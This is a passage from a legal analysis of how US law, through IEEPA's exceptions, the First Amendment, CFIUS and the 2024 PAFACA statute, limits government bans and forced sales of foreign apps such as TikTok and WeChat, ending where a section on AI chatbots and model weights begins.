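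Scirica distinguished between material that circulates widely in a standard form, which the Treasury cannot restrict, and material made to one buyer's specifications, which it can. Congress wanted to protect a robust exchange of information, and selling a custom product to one customer adds little to that exchange while it may give a hostile government real help.

In the TikTok cases the government argued that users create their videos by interacting with the app, so the videos do not fully exist beforehand. Nichols first answered that many people film with their phone's camera and upload a finished video later. In December he criticized the rule itself more strongly, finding that it mostly repeated the statute and wrongly treated every restriction on services such as marketing as lawful, even one meant to control information. He also noted that the Commerce Department had not mentioned the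 rule when it made its decision.

Beetlestone had to follow *Amirnazmi* because her court is in the Third Circuit, which decided that case. She declined to join a "metaphysical debate" about when a video begins to exist and asked instead why Scirica had drawn his distinction. Videos that reach a huge audience clearly count as mass-produced. The same distinction could matter for AI models, since everyone who downloads published weights gets the same file, while a chatbot writes each answer for one user.

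### The government's other replies

The government first argued that it had regulated only business. Nichols pointed to the word "indirectly" and to Congress's protection of trade in information "whether commercial or otherwise". If dealings between businesses could never fall within the exception, the word "commercial" would add nothing.

The government's September brief, *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, also argued that restricting a single service provider is different from restricting a whole medium. It warned that, on TikTok's reading, a president could not stop a foreign government from setting up its own postal system in the United States, even in wartime. This would create an "IEEPA-free zone" that, the brief argued, Congress could not have intended. Nichols thought there was "something to this argument", particularly as foreign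 governments make more use of data. But he reasoned that Congress had protected news wires from even indirect regulation, although a hostile government could also use them to spread misinformation. Beetlestone answered that Congress had deliberately created an IEEPA-free zone.

The government's lawyers also cited a 2014 provision that lets a president use IEEPA against people who profit from economic espionage online. Both judges replied that measures under that provision must still respect the exceptions. The lawyers also argued that the carve-out for espionage applied because TikTok's user data counted as "information relating to the national defense". Nichols rejected this argument because the espionage law punishes people who pass defense secrets to foreign governments, in some cases with death, and he found it implausible that users' videos and photos could be such secrets.

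The arguments about personal communication, which Beetlestone did not need to reach, centered on whether TikTok involved "a transfer of anything of value". The government argued that it did because the company profited from users' presence, and users gave it their data and a permanent license to their content. It added that some creators made a living from their videos, as the plaintiffs in Pennsylvania had said themselves.

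Nichols accepted that some communications on TikTok were worth money, but many comments, videos and messages between friends were not. He also held that only value passing between the people communicating counts. The phrase about value applies equally to letters, telegrams and phone calls, and the companies that carry them always gain something. If that gain counted, the exception would protect almost nothing. TikTok earns far more from its users than a telephone company did in 1977, but Nichols saw that as a difference of degree.

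*TikTok v. Trump and the Uncertain Future of National Security-Based Restrictions*, a 2022 article by Horowitz and Check, two government lawyers writing in a personal capacity, argued that this holding "severely misaligns with the reality of data value" and might not last. The article shows that data is valuable, but Nichols did not deny that. His point concerned who has to receive the value. The government made a better argument on appeal, that a telephone company earns money by carrying a conversation, while TikTok licenses the content and earns money from that. No appeals court has decided whether this difference matters.

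### The alternative that Commerce ignored

Nichols gave a separate reason under the APA, which requires an agency to consider reasonable alternatives before it acts. Commerce's staff had said that only a complete sale of TikTok would remove the risk, so Ross could have ordered the prohibitions to start only if talks about a sale failed. The government's lawyers conceded that the prohibitions would instead have taken effect on November 12 even if ByteDance had already sold the app.

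The government objected that the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that reviews foreign acquisitions, was handling the talks, not Ross. Nichols replied that Ross could not ignore an obvious alternative just because another part of the government was responsible for it. TikTok had also suggested storing all its US data with the American company Oracle. Ross did not seem to have considered that either, but Nichols did not hold this against him because it was unclear whether the proposal would have solved the problem.

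This ground alone was enough for an injunction, but it is the easiest for a future government to avoid. An agency can write a better memorandum that explains why it rejected each alternative, and judges will defer to much of its reasoning on national security. The exceptions are harder to avoid because they limit the power that Congress gave the president. Beetlestone added that challengers could sue over a breach of those limits even if the APA did not apply.

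### What became of the rulings

Both judges also weighed the harm on each side. TikTok had been gaining 424,000 American users a day, and people who leave a social network rarely come back. The video makers could not recover their lost income later, because the APA does not provide for damages. On the government's side, Nichols found "ample evidence" that China was a serious threat but less substantial evidence about TikTok itself. Beetlestone noted that the government described the danger in hypothetical terms.

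The government appealed Nichols's first order in October and Beetlestone's on November 12. Five days later, the Commerce Department announced that the prohibitions would not take effect "pending further legal developments". Nichols issued his December injunction anyway, because an appeals court could have lifted Beetlestone's at any time.

The government appealed again and filed its brief on January 15, 2021, five days before Trump left office. According to the trade lawyers Jeydel and Egan (2021), in *An “IEEPA-Free Zone” for TikTok and other Chinese Mobile Applications?*, the government had changed its argument. It now said that the prohibitions were aimed at metadata, such as users' locations and browsing histories, and that people could post the same videos on other platforms or on TikTok's website. An order limited to metadata from the start might well have done better under Nichols's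 test, but what Trump and the Commerce Department had already written made this one hard to present that way.

In February, while the appeals were still pending, Jeydel and Egan warned that a loss in an appeals court could restrict how later presidents used IEEPA against mobile apps. The government avoided that risk because the cases ended after Biden revoked the orders.

The TikTok rulings therefore remain those of trial judges, who do not have to follow one another, even within the same district. An appeals court's ruling binds every federal trial court in its region, and a Supreme Court ruling binds them all. The two judges also applied different standards for deciding whether the plaintiffs were likely to win. In Beetlestone's region, plaintiffs can get an injunction if their chances are "significantly better than negligible, but not necessarily more likely than not". Nichols required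 a clear showing, so his prediction is somewhat stronger evidence of how a trial would have ended.

*Walsh* and *Amirnazmi* are both appellate rulings in the government's favor. A trial judge in Washington, D.C., must follow *Walsh*, and one in Pennsylvania, New Jersey or Delaware must follow *Amirnazmi*. Elsewhere, a judge who faces a new software ban may use Beetlestone's test or Nichols's, or reject both and hold that the exceptions do not apply.

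## Free-speech limits on banning software

Congress could repeal IEEPA's exceptions. It can also pass its own ban, as it did in 2024, and the exceptions then do not apply. In either case, the First Amendment still forbids Congress to make any law "abridging the freedom of speech, or of the press", and courts hold presidents and agencies to the same rule.

In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), which upheld the 2024 law, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. A Chinese developer therefore cannot claim protection for what it does in Beijing. Americans can claim protection for their own speech and for their right to receive other people's, so First Amendment suits against software bans need American plaintiffs, such as users or a US subsidiary.

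### Strict and intermediate scrutiny

How strong a justification the government needs for restricting speech depends mostly on whether the rule is content-based or content-neutral. A content-based rule applies to speech because of its topic or message. In 1980, for example, the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law that banned picketing outside homes except in labor disputes, which made a protest's legality depend on its subject. A content-neutral rule restricts speech for some other reason, such as noise. A rule that looks neutral still counts as content-based if the government cannot justify it without referring to what people are saying, or adopted it because it disagreed with what they were saying.

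Judges apply strict scrutiny to content-based rules. They presume the rule is unconstitutional, and the government must prove that it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The government usually loses. Content-neutral rules face intermediate scrutiny, under which the government must show that the rule advances an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The government does not have to choose the least restrictive method.

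Neither test applies to some rules. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close an adult bookstore because people were using it for prostitution. The Court held that the First Amendment did not apply, even though the closure also stopped the sale of books. But a rule aimed at conduct can still trigger scrutiny if it disproportionately burdens speakers. Whether software bans do so is often disputed, because officials direct them at app stores or hosting companies, but users lose a place to speak.

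### The WeChat users' case

The first judge to block one of the 2020 app bans relied on the First Amendment. The U.S. WeChat Users Alliance, a nonprofit formed to fight the WeChat order, sued in San Francisco on August 21 with individual and business users. Tencent, WeChat's owner, was not a plaintiff. In *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump* (2020), Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the users on September 19, the day before the prohibitions were due to start.

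WeChat had about 19 million regular users in the United States, and many of them had no realistic substitute. China blocks Facebook, WhatsApp and Twitter, so WeChat was often the only way to reach relatives and colleagues there. According to the plaintiffs' evidence, four in ten Chinese people in the United States have limited English, and WeChat gave them news and services in Chinese.

One plaintiff, Elaine Peng, ran a charity that provided mental health services to the local Chinese community. Its WeChat group had 420 members, including clients, their relatives and volunteers, and most of the clients were elderly, spoke little English or both. Peng had spent about a month trying to move them to other apps, but most could not manage it. The charity also kept clients' contact details and medical information on WeChat, and she knew of no way to transfer them.

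These details mattered because a content-neutral limit on where or how people speak must leave them adequate other channels. The government argued that other apps would do, and pointed to the plaintiffs' attempts to switch. Beeler found from the evidence that they would not. She held that the users had raised serious questions about whether closing WeChat amounted to censorship or a prior restraint, an order that stops speech before it happens and that courts very rarely allow. She compared the case to a city's ban on most signs at people's homes, which the Supreme Court struck down in 1994. Ross had helped the users' case by saying publicly that WeChat would be shut down "for all practical purposes".

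Beeler also thought the ban might fail intermediate scrutiny, the test the government asked her to use. She accepted that China's activities raised serious security concerns, but much of the government's evidence was about other companies or China in general. It included a 2010 letter from members of Congress about the telecoms firms Huawei and ZTE, a later House investigation of both, and reports on the risks of 5G networks. The government's evidence on WeChat itself came from published reports, including an Australian think tank's account of Communist Party committees inside Tencent. Beeler called the evidence about WeChat "modest" and found "scant little evidence" that banning the app for everyone would address the concerns. Barring it from government devices, as Australia had done, was an obvious alternative.

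The ruling is a weaker precedent than it looks because Beeler did not find that the users would probably win. She used a standard that allows courts in her region to grant an injunction when plaintiffs raise "serious questions" and stand to lose far more than the other side. She also declined to find that the ban probably violated IEEPA's personal-communication exception, although TikTok won on that argument before Nichols eight days later. The federal appeals court for the region refused in October to suspend her injunction, according to *United States Pursues Regulatory Actions Against TikTok and WeChat* (2021), but Biden revoked the WeChat order before the court decided the government's appeal.

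### TikTok v. Garland

By 2024 the government had spent years negotiating with ByteDance and had built a much fuller record on that one company. ByteDance, its American subsidiary TikTok Inc. and two groups of users and video makers challenged the 2024 law, PAFACA, in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

That court upheld the law in December 2024. The judges agreed that Congress had targeted expressive activity and that the law therefore had to pass heightened scrutiny, according to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*. Without deciding which level applied, the majority found that the law passed even strict scrutiny, because the government had compelling reasons to stop China from collecting Americans' data and from covertly manipulating what they saw. Judge Douglas Ginsburg wrote for the majority that Americans could still read and share Chinese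 propaganda after a sale, and that Congress was targeting only China's ability to manipulate the platform in secret. Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan would have upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny.

The Supreme Court also upheld the law, but on narrower grounds. It ruled without dissent on January 17, 2025, a week after hearing argument and two days before the law took effect. The justices were unsure whether the First Amendment applied, since PAFACA regulates who may control a company, not the video makers who had sued. But closing a platform with 170 million American users clearly burdens their speech, so the Court assumed, without deciding, that the amendment applied. Justice Sonia Sotomayor would have decided that it did, because TikTok engages in expression when it selects and arranges videos.

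The Court held that the law was content-neutral as it applied to TikTok. Congress had singled out the app because of who controlled it, and TikTok could not have escaped the law by changing what it showed. The government's aim of keeping users' data from China was also unrelated to the content of their videos. Singling out one speaker can be a covert way to target its message, but the justices found that TikTok's scale, its exposure to Chinese control and the amount of sensitive data it collected justified treating it differently.

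The Court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny. TikTok did not dispute that keeping Americans' data from China was an important aim. The app recorded even users' typing rhythms, and if a user let it read the phone's contact list, it could obtain details of people who had never used TikTok. The company argued that China was unlikely to demand the data because it had better ways of getting it. The justices replied that courts must defer to Congress's predictions when those predictions are reasonable inferences from substantial evidence, even if China had not yet used ByteDance to get the data.

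TikTok proposed several alternatives to the ban, including disclosure rules and limits on data sharing. The Court held that Congress may choose among methods as long as its choice is not substantially broader than necessary. The Court also noted that TikTok could keep operating in the US if ByteDance sold it.

Beeler had applied much the same test and reached the opposite result, mostly because the evidence was different. By 2024 the government could show what data TikTok collected, that ByteDance had declined to stop sending American users' data to China to train its recommendation algorithm, and that years of talks had failed. In 2020 it could show little of this about WeChat, and its order gave Tencent no equivalent way to keep the app running by selling it.

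Wang and Lee criticize this deference in *The Exception That Persists*. They argue that courts developed it in disputes over physical infrastructure, such as Huawei's equipment, and that the Supreme Court had never before applied it to a major platform for expression. On such a platform, they write, nobody can neatly separate sensitive data from protected speech, so accepting the data argument gives the government a "blank check" over a huge forum. The objection is fair, because almost every app collects data and a government that dislikes an app's content can usually find a data argument too. But the justices required specific evidence about TikTok, and they relied only on the public record, not on the classified material the government had filed.

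The Court also did not decide TikTok's argument that Congress's wish to stop China from covertly shaping the feed was a content-based motive that tainted the whole law. It found that Congress would have passed the law for the data reason alone, since the House report dealt overwhelmingly with data and no legislator seemed to have disputed the risk. One provision bars TikTok from cooperating with ByteDance on the recommendation algorithm after a sale, which looks like a rule about what people see rather than about data. The Court accepted the government's explanation that ByteDance trains the algorithm on users' data, so cooperation could keep that data flowing.

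Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the outcome, was glad that his colleagues had not endorsed the manipulation argument. He pointed out that journalists and publishers also make undisclosed choices about what to show, and that the First Amendment protects those choices. He had "serious reservations" about calling the law content-neutral, but thought the government had a compelling interest in protecting the data whichever test applied.

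The justices stressed that their ruling was narrow. They had ruled quickly on a new kind of technology, and they warned that "a law targeting any other speaker would by necessity entail a distinct inquiry". The government therefore cannot rely on the decision alone to ban the next foreign app. It would have to show how much data that product collects and how a foreign government could get it, which would be difficult for software that sends nothing abroad.

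### Foreign propaganda and the right to receive it

If the government banned software only because of foreign influence, challengers would probably begin with *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). Under a 1962 law, the Post Office held unsealed mail from abroad that officials considered "communist political propaganda" and delivered it only if the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont sued after the Post Office held a copy of the *Peking Review*. All eight justices who took part voted to strike the law down. Justice William Douglas reasoned that people, especially public employees such as teachers, would hesitate to ask the government for material it had condemned.

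*Lamont* binds every American court, and it is a strong precedent because the burden it struck down was so small. Readers could get the magazine by returning a card, and a ban would burden them far more. But the plaintiff knew he was reading a Chinese publication, whereas the D.C. Circuit was concerned about manipulation that TikTok's users could not detect. The Supreme Court did not mention *Lamont* in its TikTok decision, so how the two fit together is unsettled. The government also has more freedom to label foreign material than to block it. In *Meese v. Keene* (1987), the Court let the Justice Department keep classifying three Canadian films as "political propaganda" because the label did not stop anyone from showing them.

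### The International Criminal Court sanctions

*Garland* concerned an act of Congress. The best recent test of an emergency order involves sanctions rather than software. In February 2025 Trump used IEEPA to sanction officials of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. He objected to its investigations of American and Israeli personnel. His order also forbade anyone to provide services for the benefit of a sanctioned official.

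Two American human rights advocates, Matthew Smith and Akila Radhakrishnan, stopped working with the International Criminal Court's prosecutor because they feared penalties under IEEPA. Smith had been supplying evidence of atrocities against the Rohingya minority in Myanmar, and Radhakrishnan had been working on Taliban crimes against women in Afghanistan. In *Smith v. Trump*, Judge Nancy Torresen of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine ruled in their favor on July 18, 2025.

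Torresen did not need to decide whether the order was content-based, because she found that it would probably fail even intermediate scrutiny. The government said it aimed to protect American and allied personnel from prosecution, but the order prohibited any help to the prosecutor on any subject. The government did not explain how evidence about Myanmar endangered Americans or Israelis. Its lawyers also suggested that it did not intend to punish protected speech, which Torresen found hard to reconcile with their argument that an injunction would harm national security. She contrasted the order with earlier IEEPA measures against terrorist financing, which courts had upheld because they restricted little beyond the funding the government wanted to stop.

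She did not decide the advocates' other claim, that the order violated IEEPA's informational-materials exception. She thought the claim might be premature without evidence that the government would enforce the order against information. Courts are more willing to hear a First Amendment claim early, because people who fear a penalty may stop speaking before anyone enforces the rule.

The injunction covers only Smith and Radhakrishnan. It left in place the sanctions on six foreign people, as the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, a research center, pointed out. As of June 2026, the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Smith v. Trump* listed no appeal of the injunction. On September 28, 2026, the court refused to dismiss the case, according to *Court Denies Trump Administration's Bid to Dismiss Case Challenging ICC Sanctions* (2026), a press release from the ACLU, the civil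 liberties group that represents the two advocates. The court again found a "strong likelihood" of a First Amendment violation. It added that, on the advocates' reasonable reading, the order was "incompatible" with IEEPA. The ruling, which is not final, revives the claim that Torresen had set aside.

Judges elsewhere have gone further. Also in July 2025, Judge Jesse Furman of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York held in *Rona v. Trump* (2025) that the order was content-based and failed strict scrutiny. He permanently barred the government from enforcing it against the plaintiffs. In May 2026 a judge in Washington suspended the sanctions on Francesca Albanese, the United Nations expert on the occupied Palestinian territories, after her husband and daughter sued (Global Sanctions, *US Court grants temporary injunction blocking US ICC sanctions on Francesca Albanese*,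 2026). The government appealed two days later.

In the Albanese ruling, the judge found that the daughter had probably suffered a constitutional injury even though the Treasury had given her a limited license, according to the ACLU's *Plaintiffs Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026), a filing in the Maine case. This reasoning suggests that licensing approved users would not necessarily protect a software ban from a First Amendment challenge.

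In October 2026 Judge Furman barred sanctions on two American rights groups for working with the International Criminal Court (The Jerusalem Post, *US judge bars sanctions on human rights orgs for working with ICC*). On November 23 the same court made the protection permanent and extended it to all Americans, the first ruling against these sanctions to do so (Hurowitz 2026, *Why a Case Against ICC Sanctions Is a Major Victory for Palestine*). The ruling's breadth may be vulnerable on appeal because the Supreme Court limited nationwide injunctions in *Trump v. CASA*.

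Secretary of State Marco Rubio meanwhile announced on October 9 that the administration had extended the sanctions to the ICC itself, according to Akram-Boshar (2026) in *Federal Judge Permanently Bars Trump From Penalizing Groups Working With the ICC*. A software case could end similarly, with Americans winning the right to communicate with a foreign developer that remains under sanctions.

### Computer code as speech

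In the WeChat and TikTok cases, courts treated software as a place where people speak. Code can also itself be speech, because programmers publish it to share ideas. The main cases on code as speech arose in the 1990s, when the government restricted exports of encryption software and treated posting such code online as an export.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and officials told him he needed a license. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for him two to one. It held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is expression when cryptographers use it to exchange ideas. It also held that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint because officials had almost unlimited discretion and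 applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. Later that year, the appeals court agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion. The government then relaxed its encryption rules, and the rehearing never took place. Lawyers still cite *Bernstein* for its reasoning, but courts do not have to follow it.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) carries more weight. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption code on a website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department allowed him to export the code in a printed book but required a license for the electronic version. The federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee held that the First Amendment protects source code. The judges compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The holding binds federal trial courts in those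 four states, and other courts may choose to follow it.

*Junger* still allows the government to regulate code. Because a program also does things when someone runs it, the court called for intermediate scrutiny, the same test that PAFACA passed. The government had changed the encryption rules by then, so the court sent the case back to the trial judge without deciding whether they met that test. Both Bernstein and Junger had sued over source code, and neither court ruled on compiled programs, which machines run and people rarely read, or on anything like the weights of an AI model.

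## Forced sales: the 2020 divestment order and the 2024 TikTok law

The US government has twice tried to force a sale of TikTok, through a presidential order in August 2020 and through PAFACA in 2024. Both measures targeted the app's ownership, which a ban on hosting or app stores would leave unchanged. Neither relies on IEEPA, so IEEPA's exceptions for information and personal communication do not limit them.

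### How the government can undo a purchase

CFIUS is a committee of nine senior officials, including the secretaries of the Treasury, State, Defense and Commerce, that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for national security risks. Evans (2026) covers its history in *Trade, Tariffs, Sanctions and Security*. President Gerald Ford set up the committee in 1975. Congress wrote the review process into section 721 of the Defense Production Act in 1988, after Japanese companies had bought several American firms, some of them in defense. Congress widened the committee's powers in 2007, after a company from the United Arab Emirates tried to buy operations at six American ports, and again in 2018.

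The committee can approve a deal, agree with the companies on conditions that reduce the risk, or send the case to the president, who can prohibit it. Companies often submit a deal before completing it. If they do not, the committee can review it afterwards, and the president can order the buyer to sell.

The president must first find credible evidence that the foreign buyer might take action that threatens national security, and must also find that no other law except IEEPA is adequate to deal with the threat. Congress barred courts from reviewing these findings, but a company can still bring a constitutional claim. One succeeded in 2014, when the federal appeals court in Washington held that Ralls, a Chinese-owned wind-farm developer, should have had a chance to see and answer the unclassified evidence against it.

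Evans counts only five blocked deals between 1975 and 2018. In one, in 1990, a Chinese company had to sell an American maker of aircraft parts because officials feared that China's military would obtain jet-engine technology. Evans argues that judges should defer to the president when the aim is to keep something valuable from an adversary, as in that case, and much less when the aim is to protect an American industry. Fears about TikTok's data fall in the first group.

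This power applies only to acquisitions. A Chinese company that builds its own product and offers it to Americans over the internet, as DeepSeek did with its chatbot, has not bought an American business, so CFIUS has no acquisition to unwind. ByteDance was subject to the power because it had bought Musical.ly.

### The order of August 14, 2020

ByteDance bought Musical.ly, a video app founded in China that operated mainly in the United States, and in August 2018 moved its users to TikTok accounts. Neither company had submitted the deal to CFIUS, which opened a review in 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin, the committee's chair, said it had unanimously recommended the divestment order to protect users' personal data (U.S. Treasury, *Statement by Secretary Steven T. Mnuchin on the President's Decision*, 2020). He described Musical.ly as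 "now known as TikTok".

Trump's 2020 order, published in the Federal Register as *Regarding the Acquisition of Musical.ly by ByteDance Ltd*, states that ByteDance had merged its own TikTok app with Musical.ly's to make a single product. But Trump ordered ByteDance to give up any asset, "wherever located", that supported TikTok in the United States. Read literally, this covered software that ByteDance had written itself in China.

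ByteDance had 90 days to divest, until November 12, and CFIUS could extend the deadline by no more than 30 days. The Commerce Department's ban on hosting TikTok was due to start the same day, November 12. ByteDance also had to hand over American users' data, destroy every copy it held, and report its progress to CFIUS each week. CFIUS could reject a buyer within ten business days and could send officials into TikTok's American offices to inspect its systems and interview its staff.

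On November 10, 2020, two days before the deadline, TikTok and ByteDance asked the appeals court in Washington to review the order (TikTok, 2020). They argued that the government was taking their property without compensation and had denied them due process. The court paused the case at both sides' request before deciding these claims. It was still paused in February 2025, with the government filing a status report every 60 days.

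A forced sale also needed Beijing's cooperation. Later in August 2020, China added the type of algorithm that social media platforms use to its list of restricted exports, so ByteDance would need a Chinese license to export TikTok's algorithm, the part that a buyer would most want. Chinese officials have since indicated that they could use these controls to block a sale.

### Project Texas

With the lawsuit on hold, TikTok tried to persuade the government that it could protect Americans' data without a change of owner. In January 2023 it formally announced Project Texas, named after the home state of the American cloud company Oracle. A new American subsidiary would control access to US users' data. Oracle would store the data, monitor the subsidiary and be able to inspect TikTok's source code. TikTok said that all new US user data had gone to Oracle's servers since July 2022.

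Data stored in Texas can still be read in Beijing if an employee there has a password. In 2022 BuzzFeed News reported, based on leaked recordings of internal meetings, that ByteDance staff in China had repeatedly accessed American users' data. TikTok told Congress in 2023 that some data on paid creators was in China. By August 2023, according to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, TikTok was restricting the Oracle employees who were supposed to check its code. CFIUS and the Justice Department declined to comment on the plan, citing confidentiality obligations. Congress acted before TikTok and the government reached an agreement.

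### What Congress prohibited in 2024

*House Report 118-417*, the U.S. House of Representatives' report on PAFACA, explains that the United States had restricted foreign ownership of broadcasters for more than a century but had no equivalent rule for apps. President Joe Biden signed the act on April 24, 2024. Its text appears in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Prohibition on transfer of personally identifiable sensitive data of United States individuals* (2024), a companion law that forbids data brokers to sell Americans' sensitive data to foreign adversaries. Wang and Lee object that PAFACA uses foreign ownership as its legal basis and leaves weak domestic privacy rules unchanged. The companion law addresses a small part of this objection, since brokers can no longer lawfully sell a foreign adversary the data it might have taken from an app, but it does not limit what American companies collect.

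PAFACA applies to apps controlled by a foreign adversary, meaning China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. A company meets this test if it has its headquarters or main place of business in one of those countries, or is organized under that country's laws. It also meets the test if people or companies from those countries own at least 20 percent of it, directly or indirectly, or if it is subject to their direction or control, whatever the size of their stake. A company with 19.9 percent Chinese ownership therefore falls below the ownership threshold but could still be covered if its Chinese owners direct or control it.

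The 2024 act names ByteDance and TikTok, so it automatically covers any website or app that ByteDance operates, whatever it does. For the act to cover another company's app, the company must meet the control test and a separate definition of a "covered company", based on user accounts, shared content and audience size, and the president must determine that it poses a significant threat to national security. The president must first publish a notice and, at least 30 days before the determination, send Congress a public report that describes the specific concern and the assets the owner would need to sell. The act also allowed the president to designate TikTok this way if a court struck down the act's direct application to it.

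Once the 2024 act applies, nobody may distribute, maintain or update the app for users in the United States through an app store or other marketplace, or provide internet hosting that enables this. The ban covers fewer activities than the Commerce Department's 2020 list. Before the ban starts, the owner must give users a copy of their data on request.

The 2024 law's prohibitions do not apply after a "qualified divestiture". The president must determine, through an interagency process, that a foreign adversary no longer controls the app and that the sale rules out any "operational relationship" between the American business and its former affiliates, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm or an agreement to share data. Congress gave ByteDance 270 days to sell, until January 19, 2025. The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, but only after certifying to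 Congress that there was a path to a sale, significant progress towards it and binding legal agreements to complete it.

Under PAFACA, an app store or host that breaks the ban faces a civil fine of up to $5,000 for each American user who accessed, maintained or updated the app as a result. With 170 million users, the maximum would be $850 billion. An owner who fails to hand over user data faces a fine of up to $500 for each user affected. The Attorney General cannot use the act against individual users. The Congressional Research Service notes that the act does not penalize an owner simply for refusing to sell. Trump's 2020 order required ByteDance to sell TikTok, whereas under PAFACA it could keep the app and lose its American distributors. The fines for breaking the ban fall on companies such as Apple, Google and Oracle.

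Only the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., can hear challenges to the act, and anyone challenging a later decision under it has 90 days to file.

### A year without enforcement

The Supreme Court upheld PAFACA two days before the deadline. On January 18, 2025 TikTok shut down its American service, and Apple and Google removed the app from their stores. A few hours later Trump, who was due to take office on January 20, promised more time, and the service came back.

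Trump then suspended enforcement five times. The first order, signed on his first day in office, lasted until April 5, 2025, and the next three moved the date to June 19, September 17 and December 16. The fifth, *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security* (2025), added 120 days from September 25, until January 23, 2026. The longest extension Congress had allowed would have ended in April 2025.

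Trump's orders directed the Justice Department not to enforce the prohibitions, but they were not extensions under the statute. He made none of the required certifications, and in the September order he acknowledged that the prohibitions "became effective on January 19, 2025". The department could not penalize anyone during the suspension or later punish companies for what they did during it. Trump also directed the Attorney General to write to service providers that there had been "no violation of the Act", which is hard to reconcile with his acknowledgment that the act was already in force.

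Trump based his authority on the Constitution and laws in general, and on the fact that Congress had put only the Attorney General in charge of enforcing PAFACA. He warned that any attempt by states or private parties to enforce it would encroach on the executive's powers. Presidents have wide discretion over which cases to bring, but they normally use it to set priorities among many offenders. Here the government declined to apply a law to the one product Congress had written it for. Under the act, the Attorney General "shall" investigate potential violations and "shall" pursue enforcement after finding one, but "may" bring a lawsuit. The critics who later sued rely heavily on that contrast.

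The letters reduced the app stores' risk but did not remove it. A later president could revoke the instruction, and the companies would then have to argue that the government had no right to go back on its assurance.

### The joint venture of January 2026

In the September order Trump also approved a sale in advance, determining that a framework agreement would count as a qualified divestiture "once its implementation agreements are executed". A new American company, less than 20 percent owned by ByteDance and its affiliates, would run TikTok in the United States and control the algorithm, the code and decisions about which content to remove. An American company would store the sensitive data, and outside security partners would monitor the retraining of the recommendation system.

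At the same time, Trump replaced the original terms of his 2020 divestment order, including the weekly reports and CFIUS's right to reject a buyer, with a single condition. The prohibition on ByteDance's ownership would end if CFIUS signed an agreement with certain investors.

The new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC, announced the completed deal on January 22, 2026, one day before the suspension ran out. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, which CBS News' *Tech investors sue Trump administration, accusing it of violating TikTok ban* describes as just below the cap. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX are the three lead investors, with 15 percent each. A group that included affiliates of Susquehanna and General Atlantic and the computer entrepreneur Michael Dell took the rest.

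ByteDance still owns the recommendation algorithm and licenses it to the joint venture, which retrains, tests and updates it on American users' data. ByteDance's American subsidiaries continue to handle e-commerce, advertising and marketing. Shou Chew, the chief executive of ByteDance's global TikTok business, sits on the new company's board.

Whether this complies with PAFACA depends mostly on what counts as an operational relationship. The government can argue that only the joint venture now operates the algorithm, so a license to use ByteDance's code is not "cooperation" in running it. That reading is possible, but a license that requires no further contact is very different from one under which ByteDance supplies improvements, and the public terms do not make clear which kind this is. The advertising and e-commerce arrangements are harder to defend because ByteDance itself runs part of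 the American business through them. Still, Congress left the decision to the president, and a court may be reluctant to overrule him.

Beijing's agreement mattered as much as Washington's. When the deal closed, Trump thanked President Xi Jinping for "ultimately, approving" it.

The government has since treated the ownership question as settled. A separate 2022 law bans TikTok, and any successor app from an entity that ByteDance owns, from federal devices. In a July 2026 Techdirt post, Mike Masnick criticized government lawyers for concluding that officials could use TikTok again. He noted that ByteDance still holds a 19.9 percent stake and that users never had to switch to a new app.

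### Tan v. Trump

On March 5, 2026, two California software engineers, Zhaocheng Anthony Tan and Garrett Reid, challenged the suspensions and the sale in the appeals court in Washington. Tan owns shares in Alphabet and Reid in Meta, both competitors of TikTok. A former ByteDance employee later joined them under the name John Doe.

Their lawyer's filing, Ballou's *Procedural Motions* (2026), includes Doe's allegations that the American and global companies still share software, AI models and staff after the sale, and that ByteDance employees ask for and receive aggregated data on American users. The petitioners also allege that Trump rejected an offer $6 billion higher, and that the winning investors had given money to his political projects or invested in his businesses. No court has tested these claims. The petitioners want the court to declare the suspensions and the approval unlawful and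 to order the Attorney General to investigate.

The government has moved to dismiss the petition on grounds of timing and standing, the requirement that plaintiffs show an injury of their own. It argues that the last decision anyone could challenge was the order of September 25, 2025, which would put the March petition well past the 90-day limit. The petitioners count from January 22, 2026, when Trump announced that the deal was final, so by their count they filed after 42 days. The government's position is awkward because the deal was only a framework in September. Its implementation agreements were unsigned, and Trump had made his approval conditional on them. If the 90 days began then, they would have ended in December, before the public knew the final terms.

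The government looks stronger on standing, at least against the shareholders. Courts generally treat a fall in a company's share price as the company's injury, and neither Alphabet nor Meta has sued. Reid also uses TikTok and complains about access to his data, which is closer to the harm Congress had in mind. Doe says the deal led to his dismissal and reduced the value of his ByteDance stock, and the government replies that his employer, not the president, dismissed him.

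On July 20 the court referred the motion to the judges who will hear the whole case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*. The case was still pending in mid-November 2026. If the petitioners lose on standing, it is unclear who could challenge a president's refusal to enforce PAFACA, since the companies that benefit have no reason to.

### Does the act cover a chatbot or a file of weights?

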